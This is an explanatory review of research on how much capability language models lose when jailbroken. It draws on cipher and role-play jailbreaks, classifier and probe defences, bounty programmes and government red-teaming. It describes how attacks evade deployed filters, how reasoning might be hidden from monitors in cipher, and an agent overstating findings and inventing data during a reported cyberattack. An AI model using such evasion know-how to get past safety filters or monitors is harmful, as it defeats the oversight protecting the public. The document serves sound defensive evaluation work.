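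The researchers tested three small open-weight models, according to their slides. In the results shown for one of these, Qwen3 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often after the training, and human readers found the answers less usable and often nonsensical. The slides also state that jailbroken models without such training usually give correct and usable harmful content, contrary to the idea that most jailbroken answers are worthless.

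A related defence targets automated attacks, which keep revising a prompt until a judge model classifies the reply as a success. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) uses a separate model to write harmless replies that look harmful, so the attack stops searching before it finds a real weakness.

Both defences work best against attackers who rely on low-cost automated judges. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a better judge, or the patience to read the replies, could still pick out the useful ones. The defence makes that attacker work harder, but it removes capability only to the extent that the model no longer produces good answers at all.

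### Who would notice a wrong answer

Whether a false answer stops an attacker depends on how easily they can check it. The honeypots in *Training with Honeypots* are often absurd. One reply about sending hate mail recommends invisible stamps. Any human reader would recognize the advice as false, but four automated judges, including one based on Souly and colleagues' work, classified the reply as harmful. The subtle errors that Panfilov and colleagues describe are harder to spot because nothing in the wording reveals them.

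Mistakes are easier to notice in some answers than in others. A user can run code to see whether it works, and an agent's owner can see whether it sent the message. A laboratory procedure is harder to check, since an error in one step may show up only after days of work. Even then, a beginner may not know whether the instructions were wrong or their own technique was poor.

The attackers who most need a model's help are the least able to check its answers. Souly and colleagues chose forbidden questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. That person could check a jailbroken answer, but could also have found it without the model. A novice who asks for knowledge that is hard to look up has no independent way to check what the model says.

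An attacker can ask the same question several times and compare the replies. If a jailbroken model answers correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five replies will be correct about 68% of the time. Even when only two are correct, the correct answer will often be the most common one, because random errors tend to differ. Comparing replies works better for short answers than for long procedures. It doesn't help if the model makes the same error every time, as it might when it consistently misreads a disguised request or tends to falsify that kind of answer.

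## The 2026 measurements on frontier models

If a jailbreak makes answers worse mainly because the model has trouble reading the question, more capable models should lose less. The 2024 and 2025 experiments provided little evidence on this because each covered only a few models. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published a much larger test on recent Claude models. The average jailbreak tax fell from 33.1% for the weakest model to 7.7% for the strongest.

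### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five models

The five models, roughly from least to most capable, were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and colleagues first tested Opus 4.6 at its standard setting, where it scored well below Anthropic's published results. They therefore also tested it with maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before it answers.

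Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed filters before. Some were outside researchers who had reported weaknesses to Anthropic for a reward, and others were expert testers at the British and American governments' AI institutes. The rest came from published papers. Nineteen of the 28 put the question into some kind of cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role play, misleading instructions or added text. All 28 are fixed procedures that a program can apply to any question, so no second model has to rewrite the question, which could change it.

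The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous biology. WMDP mostly tests recall of facts relevant to biological weapons. GPQA Diamond, which also covers physics and chemistry, requires much more reasoning. VCT covers practical virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step work with DNA.

A determined attacker would reword a request to get the best answer. To imitate this, Zhu and colleagues combined each jailbreak with ten prompting strategies, such as asking for the answer directly, asking for long reasoning first, or having the model criticise its own answer. They kept the best of the ten scores for each jailbreak on each test, and did the same without a jailbreak. No strategy was best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations of model, test and jailbreak. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when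 asked directly, while the strongest models gained more from strategies that split the work into stages.

Picking the best of ten strategies requires the right answers, which an attacker usually doesn't have. The method isn't unrealistic, because an attacker could practise on harmless questions and use the strategy that worked best there. But it shows what a careful attacker might achieve, not what a typical one would.

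### The strongest model lost little, except on one test

The table gives normal accuracy, average accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks and the resulting tax for the weakest and strongest configurations.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal | Jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal | Jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
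| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT (text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

The same calculation gives an average tax of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 at its standard setting. The decline is fairly steady and doesn't depend on the two extremes.

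The 7.7% average tax for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking is less representative than it looks, because CloningScenarios accounts for 24.5 of the 38.7 points that the five taxes in the last column add up to. Without that test, the average would be 3.5%, while the average for Haiku 4.5 would barely change.

CloningScenarios also seems to be a very small test. Every normal score on it is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests it has 33 questions, so the model's 97.0% would be 32 right answers. The drop to 73.2% amounts to about eight questions, which is too many to attribute to chance, but the exact size of the tax on this test is uncertain.

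Thinking at length raised the tax on CloningScenarios from 17% to 25% because it improved normal accuracy (from 75.8% to 97.0%) more than jailbroken accuracy (from 62.7% to 73.2%). The tax measures what the attacker loses compared with an ordinary user of the same model, but an attacker may care more about how good the answers are. By that standard, the strongest configuration was clearly the most useful to attack. When jailbroken, it beat Sonnet 4.5's normal score on all five tests, and on each test it either beat Opus 4.5's normal score or came within five percentage points of it.

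Lucky guesses hide some of the difference between the models. Blind guessing would score 25% on WMDP. Haiku 4.5's margin above that score fell from 57 points to 30 (a 47% loss), while the margin of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 65 to 63 (a 3% loss).

### Whether the model can read the question

The tax fell at different rates for different kinds of jailbreak. For attacks that relied on role play or misleading instructions, it dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed in single digits after that. For complex ciphers, it fell more gradually, and a few jailbreaks remained difficult for every model.

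Zhu and colleagues also ranked the jailbreaks for each model from least to most damaging. The loss of capability stayed low through the first part of the ranking and then rose steeply, and the rise came later for more capable models. This suggests that a model loses little when it can read the disguise and a great deal when it can't. If so, the average loss mostly reflects how many of the 28 disguises the model can't read, and an attacker can avoid most of it by choosing a disguise the model can read.

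To check this explanation, Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts of three of the models answering GPQA Diamond questions. Success at decoding the question correlated with accuracy at 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for ciphers, since a model can hardly answer a question it can't read. It doesn't explain the losses under the nine other jailbreaks, which the researchers leave to future work.

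Jailbreaks that added more text to a question also tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between the number of tokens added (the short chunks of text that a language model processes) and the accuracy lost was 0.69. It was 0.59 among the ciphers alone and 0.72 among the other jailbreaks alone, so the relationship isn't only due to ciphers being both longer and harder.

The strangeness of the disguised text didn't seem to affect how much capability the model lost. Zhu and colleagues measured how hard each disguised prompt was for a model to predict, and found no significant link with capability loss, with or without an allowance for length. A long run of repetitive symbols could cause a larger loss than a short, bizarre prompt. We would expect this if the model decodes step by step and has a small chance of making an error at each step. But the researchers compared existing jailbreaks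 and didn't lengthen one while keeping everything else the same, so some other feature of long jailbreaks could be responsible for the larger loss.

Length may also explain the poor result on CloningScenarios. Its questions are already long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, versus about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. The study limited each reply to 16,384 tokens, so a model working through a very long cipher may sometimes have run out of tokens. If that happened often, part of the 24.5% reflects the limit rather than the model's ability.

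### Recall and reasoning

Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by comparing the model's best score on the undisguised questions, using any strategy, with its score when it had to answer immediately. The difference averaged 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, with the other tests in between. The average jailbreak tax across models was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

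One possible reason is that the jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for reasoning. Another is that small mistakes accumulate over a chain of reasoning, whereas recalling a fact takes one step. Either would produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

The evidence that the tax rises with the need for reasoning is thin, because there are only five tests, and they also differ in subject and length. The rank correlation between the need for reasoning and the tax was 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at its standard setting. It was only 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which did badly on every test, probably because it often failed to read the question at all. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the figures in the table give 0.60, because the model lost much more on CloningScenarios than on GPQA Diamond, the test that needs the most reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call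 the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such relationship when they compared easy and hard mathematics problems. The two results are compatible because even grade-school word problems require several steps of reasoning. Harder problems may need better reasoning without being more affected by a disguise.

### Reading a cipher and thinking in one

*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) tested up to ten models on 28 ciphers, using both prompts and additional training to make them write out their reasoning in cipher. Accuracy on mathematics problems could fall significantly when a model reasoned in a cipher, even if it could accurately translate that cipher into English. Leading models reasoned well in widely known ciphers but struggled with obscure ones.

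The models tended to reason better in ciphers that were more common in their training text. Further training improved this ability only slowly. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that enciphered reasoning may be an ineffective way for current models to hide what they are doing from a monitor.

The study wasn't about jailbreaks, but its result helps explain when a jailbreak reduces a model's capability. In an ordinary exchange, the model can decode the question once, reason in plain English and then answer, so the cipher only makes reading the question harder. A filter that also checks the reasoning and the reply prevents this, so an attacker who relies on a cipher has to make the model work in cipher from beginning to end. That could considerably increase the capability loss for hidden messages. It would have much less effect on an attack that misleads the filter with added text, since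 the model can still reason in plain English.

### A first test on agents

Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their jailbreaks on an AI agent that carried out open-ended biology tasks by searching the web, calling other tools and delegating work to other agents. When they applied the ciphers in the ordinary way, the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text. A monitor would have noticed this, so the researchers adapted the jailbreaks to keep everything except web searches in cipher.

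The agent was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, so refusals could not explain a low score. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Five ciphers and four other jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, to about 35%. On the question-and-answer tests, the same model lost only 8% to 15%.

Of the nine jailbreaks, one well-known cipher lowered the agent's score by only 1.7%. With 30 tasks per jailbreak, that is too small to distinguish from no loss. The other eight each lowered the score by more than 10%, and the most damaging, which was not a cipher, lowered it by 75.6%.

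Zhu and colleagues consider these results preliminary, partly because the agent often didn't stay in cipher. Between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns remained disguised, depending on the cipher. A monitor could have read the rest, so these runs wouldn't have been successful evasions. Keeping the agent fully in cipher might well have reduced its capability more, given what Guo and colleagues found.

The 40% figure may also overstate the damage, because the researchers tried only one of many ways to adapt a jailbreak for an agent. A more skilled attacker might find a version that does less damage. The jailbreak that best evades Anthropic's filters harmed performance far more on agent tasks than on ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues think some of its text overrode the agent's instructions, which an attacker could probably fix. The 40% is therefore an unreliable estimate that could be too high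 or too low, and the cipher that caused almost no loss matters more to an attacker than the average does.

*AgentHarm*, the 2024 study in which jailbroken agents performed almost as well as usual, used a single jailbreak that left the request in plain English, so the agents didn't have to disguise their work. The difference between the two studies may therefore depend less on the use of agents than on how much of the agents' work the attacker has to hide.

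### How small losses add up

Small losses at each step compound over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in 82% of attempts (0.99^20). If a jailbreak lowers its reliability to 97% per step, it completes the task in only 54% of attempts (0.97^20). This is a relative loss of about 2% on each step and 34% on the whole task.

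Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to work out how long a task an agent can handle. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a 99% success rate per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 97%, the number falls to about 23, so a drop of two percentage points per step cuts the manageable length by two-thirds. For the same reason, a small improvement in a model can greatly help an attacker with a long project.

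The formula assumes that an agent makes errors independently and at a constant rate, and never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues found that real models depart from these assumptions. They gave models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied both the list and the plan. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but their accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

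Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of previous steps, the models made more mistakes later, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. A jailbreak that causes a few early errors could therefore reduce a model's performance more than the formula predicts if the model answers immediately, but not if it reasons first.

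Agents' errors may also cluster at a particular stage of a task instead of spreading evenly over the steps, as they did in work described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. An attacker who knows which stage is fragile can check the agent's work there or do that part themselves.

The losses multiply only if the jailbreak interferes with every step. If the agent decodes its instructions once and then works normally, the attacker loses capability only once, however long the task is. The calculation therefore applies to an agent that must stay disguised throughout, as in the test by Zhu and colleagues, and much less to one that needs a single jailbreak at the start.

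### Why two studies disagree about model size

Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and concluded that more capable models do not have a lower jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues, however, compared Claude models from several generations and found that the tax declined steeply as capability increased.

The two studies tested models of mostly different ability. Both used biology questions from WMDP. Without a jailbreak, the three Llama models scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8%, and the Claude models scored from 82.2% to 89.9%. The largest Llama model was about as good on this test as Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, which lost a third of its accuracy when jailbroken. Both studies could be right if jailbreaking causes a large loss of accuracy in models up to roughly that level and a smaller loss in more capable ones. The comparison is rough, since Zhu and colleagues reported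 the best of ten strategies and WMDP mostly tests recall.

The two studies also used different attacks. In the earlier study, the most damaging attacks had another language model rewrite the prompt. If that model changed a detail of the question, no target model could recover the original, however capable it was. Zhu and colleagues used reversible ciphers, so a better model can recover the whole question. Greater capability should therefore help a target model much more with ciphers than with rewritten prompts.

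Size is also a poor guide to whether a model can read a cipher. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on a simple task, shifting letters along the alphabet. GPT-4o got up to 36% of the ordinary phrases exactly right. Llama 3.1, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models got none right. If decoding is what lowers the tax, a family of models that can't decode at any size would show no lower tax at larger sizes.

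Other work also finds differences between developers. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tried prompting several open-weight models to reason in a simple cipher. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models could not do so legibly, even when asked only to name the capital of Hawaii, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, could. All of these models are now old, but the results suggest that Claude models had an early advantage with ciphers, which might make their jailbreak tax unusually low.

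Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research organisation FAR.AI, discussed the conflict in a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He thought the tax might simply vary between models, but that it more likely shrinks once models become capable enough. The tax's steady decline within the Claude family supports the second explanation. The main reason for doubt is that Zhu and colleagues didn't include the rewriting attacks. Running those attacks on Opus 4.6 would show whether a strong model can also keep its capabilities under them.

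### How far the results can be trusted

Anthropic made all the models in the study and employed the researchers. This is less worrying than it might be, because the result is inconvenient for the company. Its models would have been easier to defend as safe if jailbreaking had made them much less capable. But the researchers withheld the full jailbreaks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

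The tests may understate the tax because they used multiple-choice questions. In the two-turn strategies, the model received the answer options in plain text, even when a cipher had hidden the question. A model that only partly understood the question could have worked out the rest from the options. Real attackers want instructions or explanations and have no list of options to offer. A long answer also gives the model more chances to make a mistake than choosing a letter does.

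In another respect, the tests may overstate the loss of capability, because Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. The questions were harmless, but a model might still refuse to answer because the jailbreak looked suspicious, and it would then appear to have lost ability.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that the loss on harmless biology carries over to dangerous biology, and their experiment can't test this. If Claude models deliberately gave flawed answers to dangerous questions, as some other models do, the loss on those questions could be well above 7.7%.

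Anthropic has since released more capable models, including Claude Fable 5. The trend suggests that they would lose even less to the same 28 jailbreaks, at least on single questions. That improvement would be hard to detect with these tests, because Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking already lost nothing on average on ProtocolQA and 2.3% on WMDP. Measured losses were much larger on longer tasks, so newer models have more room to improve there.

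There seems to be no published replication on another developer's leading models. The nearest evidence comes from small open-weight models. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that a Qwen model and a Llama model lost almost no capability under some methods of removing their safeguards and a large part of it under others.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from four developers, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded how often jailbreaks worked and what they cost to find. It also checked that the replies were relevant and covered specific points, which is a much stricter test than looking for a refusal. But it did not measure how well each model answers without its safeguards, which is needed to calculate the tax.

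Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI lacked this baseline for most of the models and that developers were best placed to measure the loss. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues had suggested that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. This would let outsiders test genuinely harmful requests in areas where they can check the answers, such as cybersecurity.

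## Attempts to break deployed filters, with evasion and capability measured together

Most studies of the jailbreak tax measure how much worse a jailbreak makes a model's answers, without checking whether the jailbreak still gets past a current filter. The average tax can therefore overstate an attacker's loss, as it does for Claude Opus 4.6, or understate it. For example, if a filter blocks nine jailbreaks with a tax of 5% each and lets through one with a tax of 60%, the average tax is 10.5%, but an attacker who gets through loses 60%.

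To learn how much capability attackers lose when they evade a deployed filter, researchers have to measure both evasion and capability for the same jailbreaks. The most detailed public results are about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned such rules into training data. A model without safeguards wrote harmful and harmless examples for each category in the rules, and the researchers varied these by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They trained the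 separate message and reply classifiers on these examples. The reply classifier updated its prediction with every token, so it could cut off a harmful answer partway through. Developers can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

In automated tests that included jailbreaks absent from the training data, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

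*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange classifier that replaced this pair. It assesses the user's message alone, then reassesses the whole exchange as the reply grows. It used about 50% more computation than the pair.

Anthropic reduced the computation needed by running the more demanding classifier only on exchanges flagged by a lighter first check. The first check doesn't refuse anything, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first check escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

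The cheap check in the final system is a probe. It multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger it. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

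On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. But the recordings were old, and none of the attackers were adapting their attacks to fool the probe.

Probes are especially relevant to the jailbreak tax because a model can't answer a disguised question well without decoding its meaning, so the model's activations should contain some trace of that meaning. A disguise the model couldn't decode might evade the probe, but it would also ruin the answer. If this held for every attack, evading a probe would always reduce capability. It may not hold, because a probe detects only patterns similar to those in its training data, and a model could represent the same meaning in a pattern unlike any of them.

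### What it takes to break them

Anthropic tested both generations by paying people to attack them. For the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of them got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six answered in similar detail to the unguarded model. The filter was an early version that refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Anthropic has since said that participants in its bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

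The half-detail standard combines evasion and answer quality in one result. A jailbreak that passes the filter every time counts as a failure if its answers keep only 40% of the detail, but as a success if they keep 60%. A low success rate could therefore mean that the filter blocked the attacks or that the attacks degraded the answers. The marking also measures whether expected details are present, not whether the instructions would work.

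Cunningham and colleagues used the same threshold in 2026. They counted a jailbreak as a serious weakness if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many such weaknesses participants found in each design.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
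| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old design's, but it rests on only two weaknesses. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have exposed about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. That is also less than half the old rate, and the larger numbers make it better evidence of a real improvement.

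Anthropic changed the test between designs, which complicates the comparison. For the last two designs, it raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. The higher reward and the practice questions should have helped the attackers, so they are unlikely to explain why the later designs did better.

The time needed to find a weakness didn't rise steadily. Four of the 13 weaknesses in the old design worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported taking an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The single weakness in the final system took 30 hours and did not work on all eight. These times cover only the people who succeeded. Everyone who attacked the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, most of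 it without finding a weakness.

Bounty programmes also don't attract every kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, which no participant had done. The testers put in substantial effort and used automated tools.

### From costly attacks to a cheap one

Anthropic predicted that attackers would find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's capability, based on a comparison of two attacks on the old design. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak. One attack reduced its score to 32.3%, only 7 points better than guessing, and the other reduced it to 49%, a drop of about a third.

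Cunningham and colleagues published these results in January 2026. By May, Zhu and colleagues had measured an attack that did almost no damage.

For each of their 28 jailbreaks, they combined the loss of accuracy on harmless questions with a new measurement of evasion. They applied the jailbreak to 25 forbidden biology questions and ran the questions and the model's replies through Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. The evasion rate is the share of these exchanges the classifier didn't block. They did this for three guarded models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

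| Jailbreaks | Evasion rate | Capability lost | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 28 | Near zero | From little to a great deal | Near zero |
| Some complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third | 35–61% |
| The closest rival to the best attack | 84% on two models | 10–14% | 72–76% |
| One automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% | At least 87% |

The last column estimates the attacker's correct answers on a first try as a share of the unguarded model's. It is the evasion rate multiplied by the share of accuracy that remains after the jailbreak.

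The complex ciphers fit the view that disguise reduces capability, since those that passed the filter made the model considerably less capable. The automated attack fits the opposing view. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it changes how the classifier behaves without altering the question, so the model can answer almost normally. Averaging across jailbreaks hides this result. For Sonnet 4.5, the average capability loss over all 28 jailbreaks was about 19%, nearly four times the largest loss from the automated attack.

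If Anthropic blocked this attack completely, the lowest tax among the remaining jailbreaks that usually get through would be 10% to 14% on two of the three models. That is higher, but probably still too low to protect much by itself. The closest alternative doesn't work on the third model, so attackers there would have to fall back on ciphers or find a new attack.

### How firm the joint result is

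With 25 questions, each one changes the evasion rate by 4 percentage points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 88%. The main finding holds despite this uncertainty, because the automated attack scored far above the many jailbreaks near zero.

A more important limitation is that the researchers measured evasion on forbidden questions but capability by accuracy on harmless ones, and they don't report how good the answers to the forbidden questions were. If the model refused a forbidden question or misunderstood it, the classifier might have let the harmless reply through, and the exchange would then have counted as an evasion. The figures in the table's final column could therefore be too high. This error is more likely for the ciphers than for the automated attack, because models often misread ciphers.

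Zhu and colleagues tested whether attacks that evade a filter better also lose more capability, using 135 variants of the automated attack from a single search. They compared the classifier's suspicion score for each variant with the accuracy that Sonnet 4.5 lost under it on GPQA Diamond. The correlation was −0.07, close to zero, and the variants with the lowest suspicion scores reduced accuracy no more than the others.

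This is direct evidence against the idea that attackers must lose more capability to evade filters better, though only for one attack on one model. Just 6 of the 135 variants were in the group that the classifier scored as least suspicious, and measurements for individual variants were noisy, which tends to hide a weak relationship. The researchers could have missed a small trade-off, but a steep one would probably have shown up when they grouped the variants, and the grouped results were flat too.

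It's unclear how well the automated attack would work against probes, because Zhu and colleagues report its results against the exchange classifier and give no separate figure for probes. Evidence from another kind of attack is encouraging. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that attackers who can retrain a model can also evade the text classifiers while losing less than 5% of its capability, but that activation probes caught them almost perfectly. The probes remained effective even when the researchers tried to train the model to fool them. This supports the argument that what a model has understood is hard to hide from a probe, but it doesn't show that probes would stop an attack that leaves the model unchanged.

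### Hacking agents and their filters

OpenAI made a similar comparison for an agent doing long hacking tasks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a public benchmark of hacking ability whose tasks can take hundreds of tool calls.

With the filters' blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, a loss of less than 1%. With blocking on, the model solved 10% of the tasks under the same jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened the filters in response.

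In this case, all the protection came from blocking. The jailbreak barely reduced capability, even over a long task. By contrast, the agents in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test, many of which had to disguise their work, lost 40% on average. The two tests also differed in subject and model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

The fall from 83% to 10% also shows how a long task gives a filter many chances to catch an attacker. Suppose every task takes 200 steps, the filter is equally likely to catch each step, and a single block ends the attempt. A filter that catches only about 1% of steps would then stop roughly 88% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. A high evasion rate on single questions may therefore be of little use for a long agent task.

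The score of zero applies only to a jailbreak that OpenAI had already found and strengthened its filters against. A new jailbreak could do much better.

When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which causes a separate loss of capability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Claude Mythos 5, without these safeguards, scored far higher. This loss comes from detection, so an attacker who evades the classifiers avoids it.

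### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has examined. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

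With the extra effort, attackers apparently got answers of nearly full quality. The institute states that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The 40-fold comparison is less informative on this point because it measures how often the model complied, not whether its answers were right.

Other subjects had much weaker protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, puts the time needed to break safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes most of the variation between systems to how much developers invest in defences. Across the models in a public attack competition, GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

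A more capable model can be easier to attack if its filter doesn't improve with it. The institute gives the example of a conversation in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitor doesn't. Ball and colleagues' theorem describes this situation, and attackers gain more from it as models lose less ability when working with disguised text.

The figures for 2026 mostly concern hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its filters, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

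GPT-5.6 followed in the summer and added filters that read the model's activations. OpenAI reported that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking tests, and some worked on long tasks such as finding security flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

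OpenAI's own tests also suggest that its filters are weaker for hacking than for biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. Many hacking requests resemble ordinary security work, which OpenAI wants to allow, so harmful ones are harder to identify.

The times of 10 minutes, 7 hours and 6 hours aren't directly comparable, because they cover different subjects and the testers had different advantages. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. Ordinary attackers have none of this and would probably need longer. Testers also gain experience and better tools with each model, so the time could stay the same even as the filters improve.

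The newest figures measure only the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its next model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra did not refuse was 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier model's 41%. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI gave no figure for how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak or how much capability an attacker would lose by using it.

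## Misuse, incidents and how developers rate a bypass

Paid testers attack the filter they are given, but criminals who find the leading models too well guarded can switch to a weaker model that nobody monitors, which may help them enough. Reports of real misuse are therefore better evidence of which models attackers choose than of how much capability they lose by using a jailbreak.

### Beating a filter or going around it

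The best-known attack using a guarded model took place in September 2025, when, according to Anthropic, hackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out an unprecedented automated cyberattack. Claude Code is a hosted service with safeguards, so the hackers had to get around them. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. A jailbreak could cause such errors, but agents also make them in ordinary use, and Anthropic published no comparison that would show whether the jailbreak caused them here. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's account.

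The law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed Anthropic's first year of threat reports, which contain evidence that AI helped unskilled attackers work at the technical level of much more capable ones. If so, any jailbreak tax was too small to cancel the benefit. But Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and the law firm warns that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

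More recent evidence suggests that many attackers do avoid it. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. The attackers used programs that developers had built for authorised testing and that steer a language model through a whole attack. The agency explained that attackers combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

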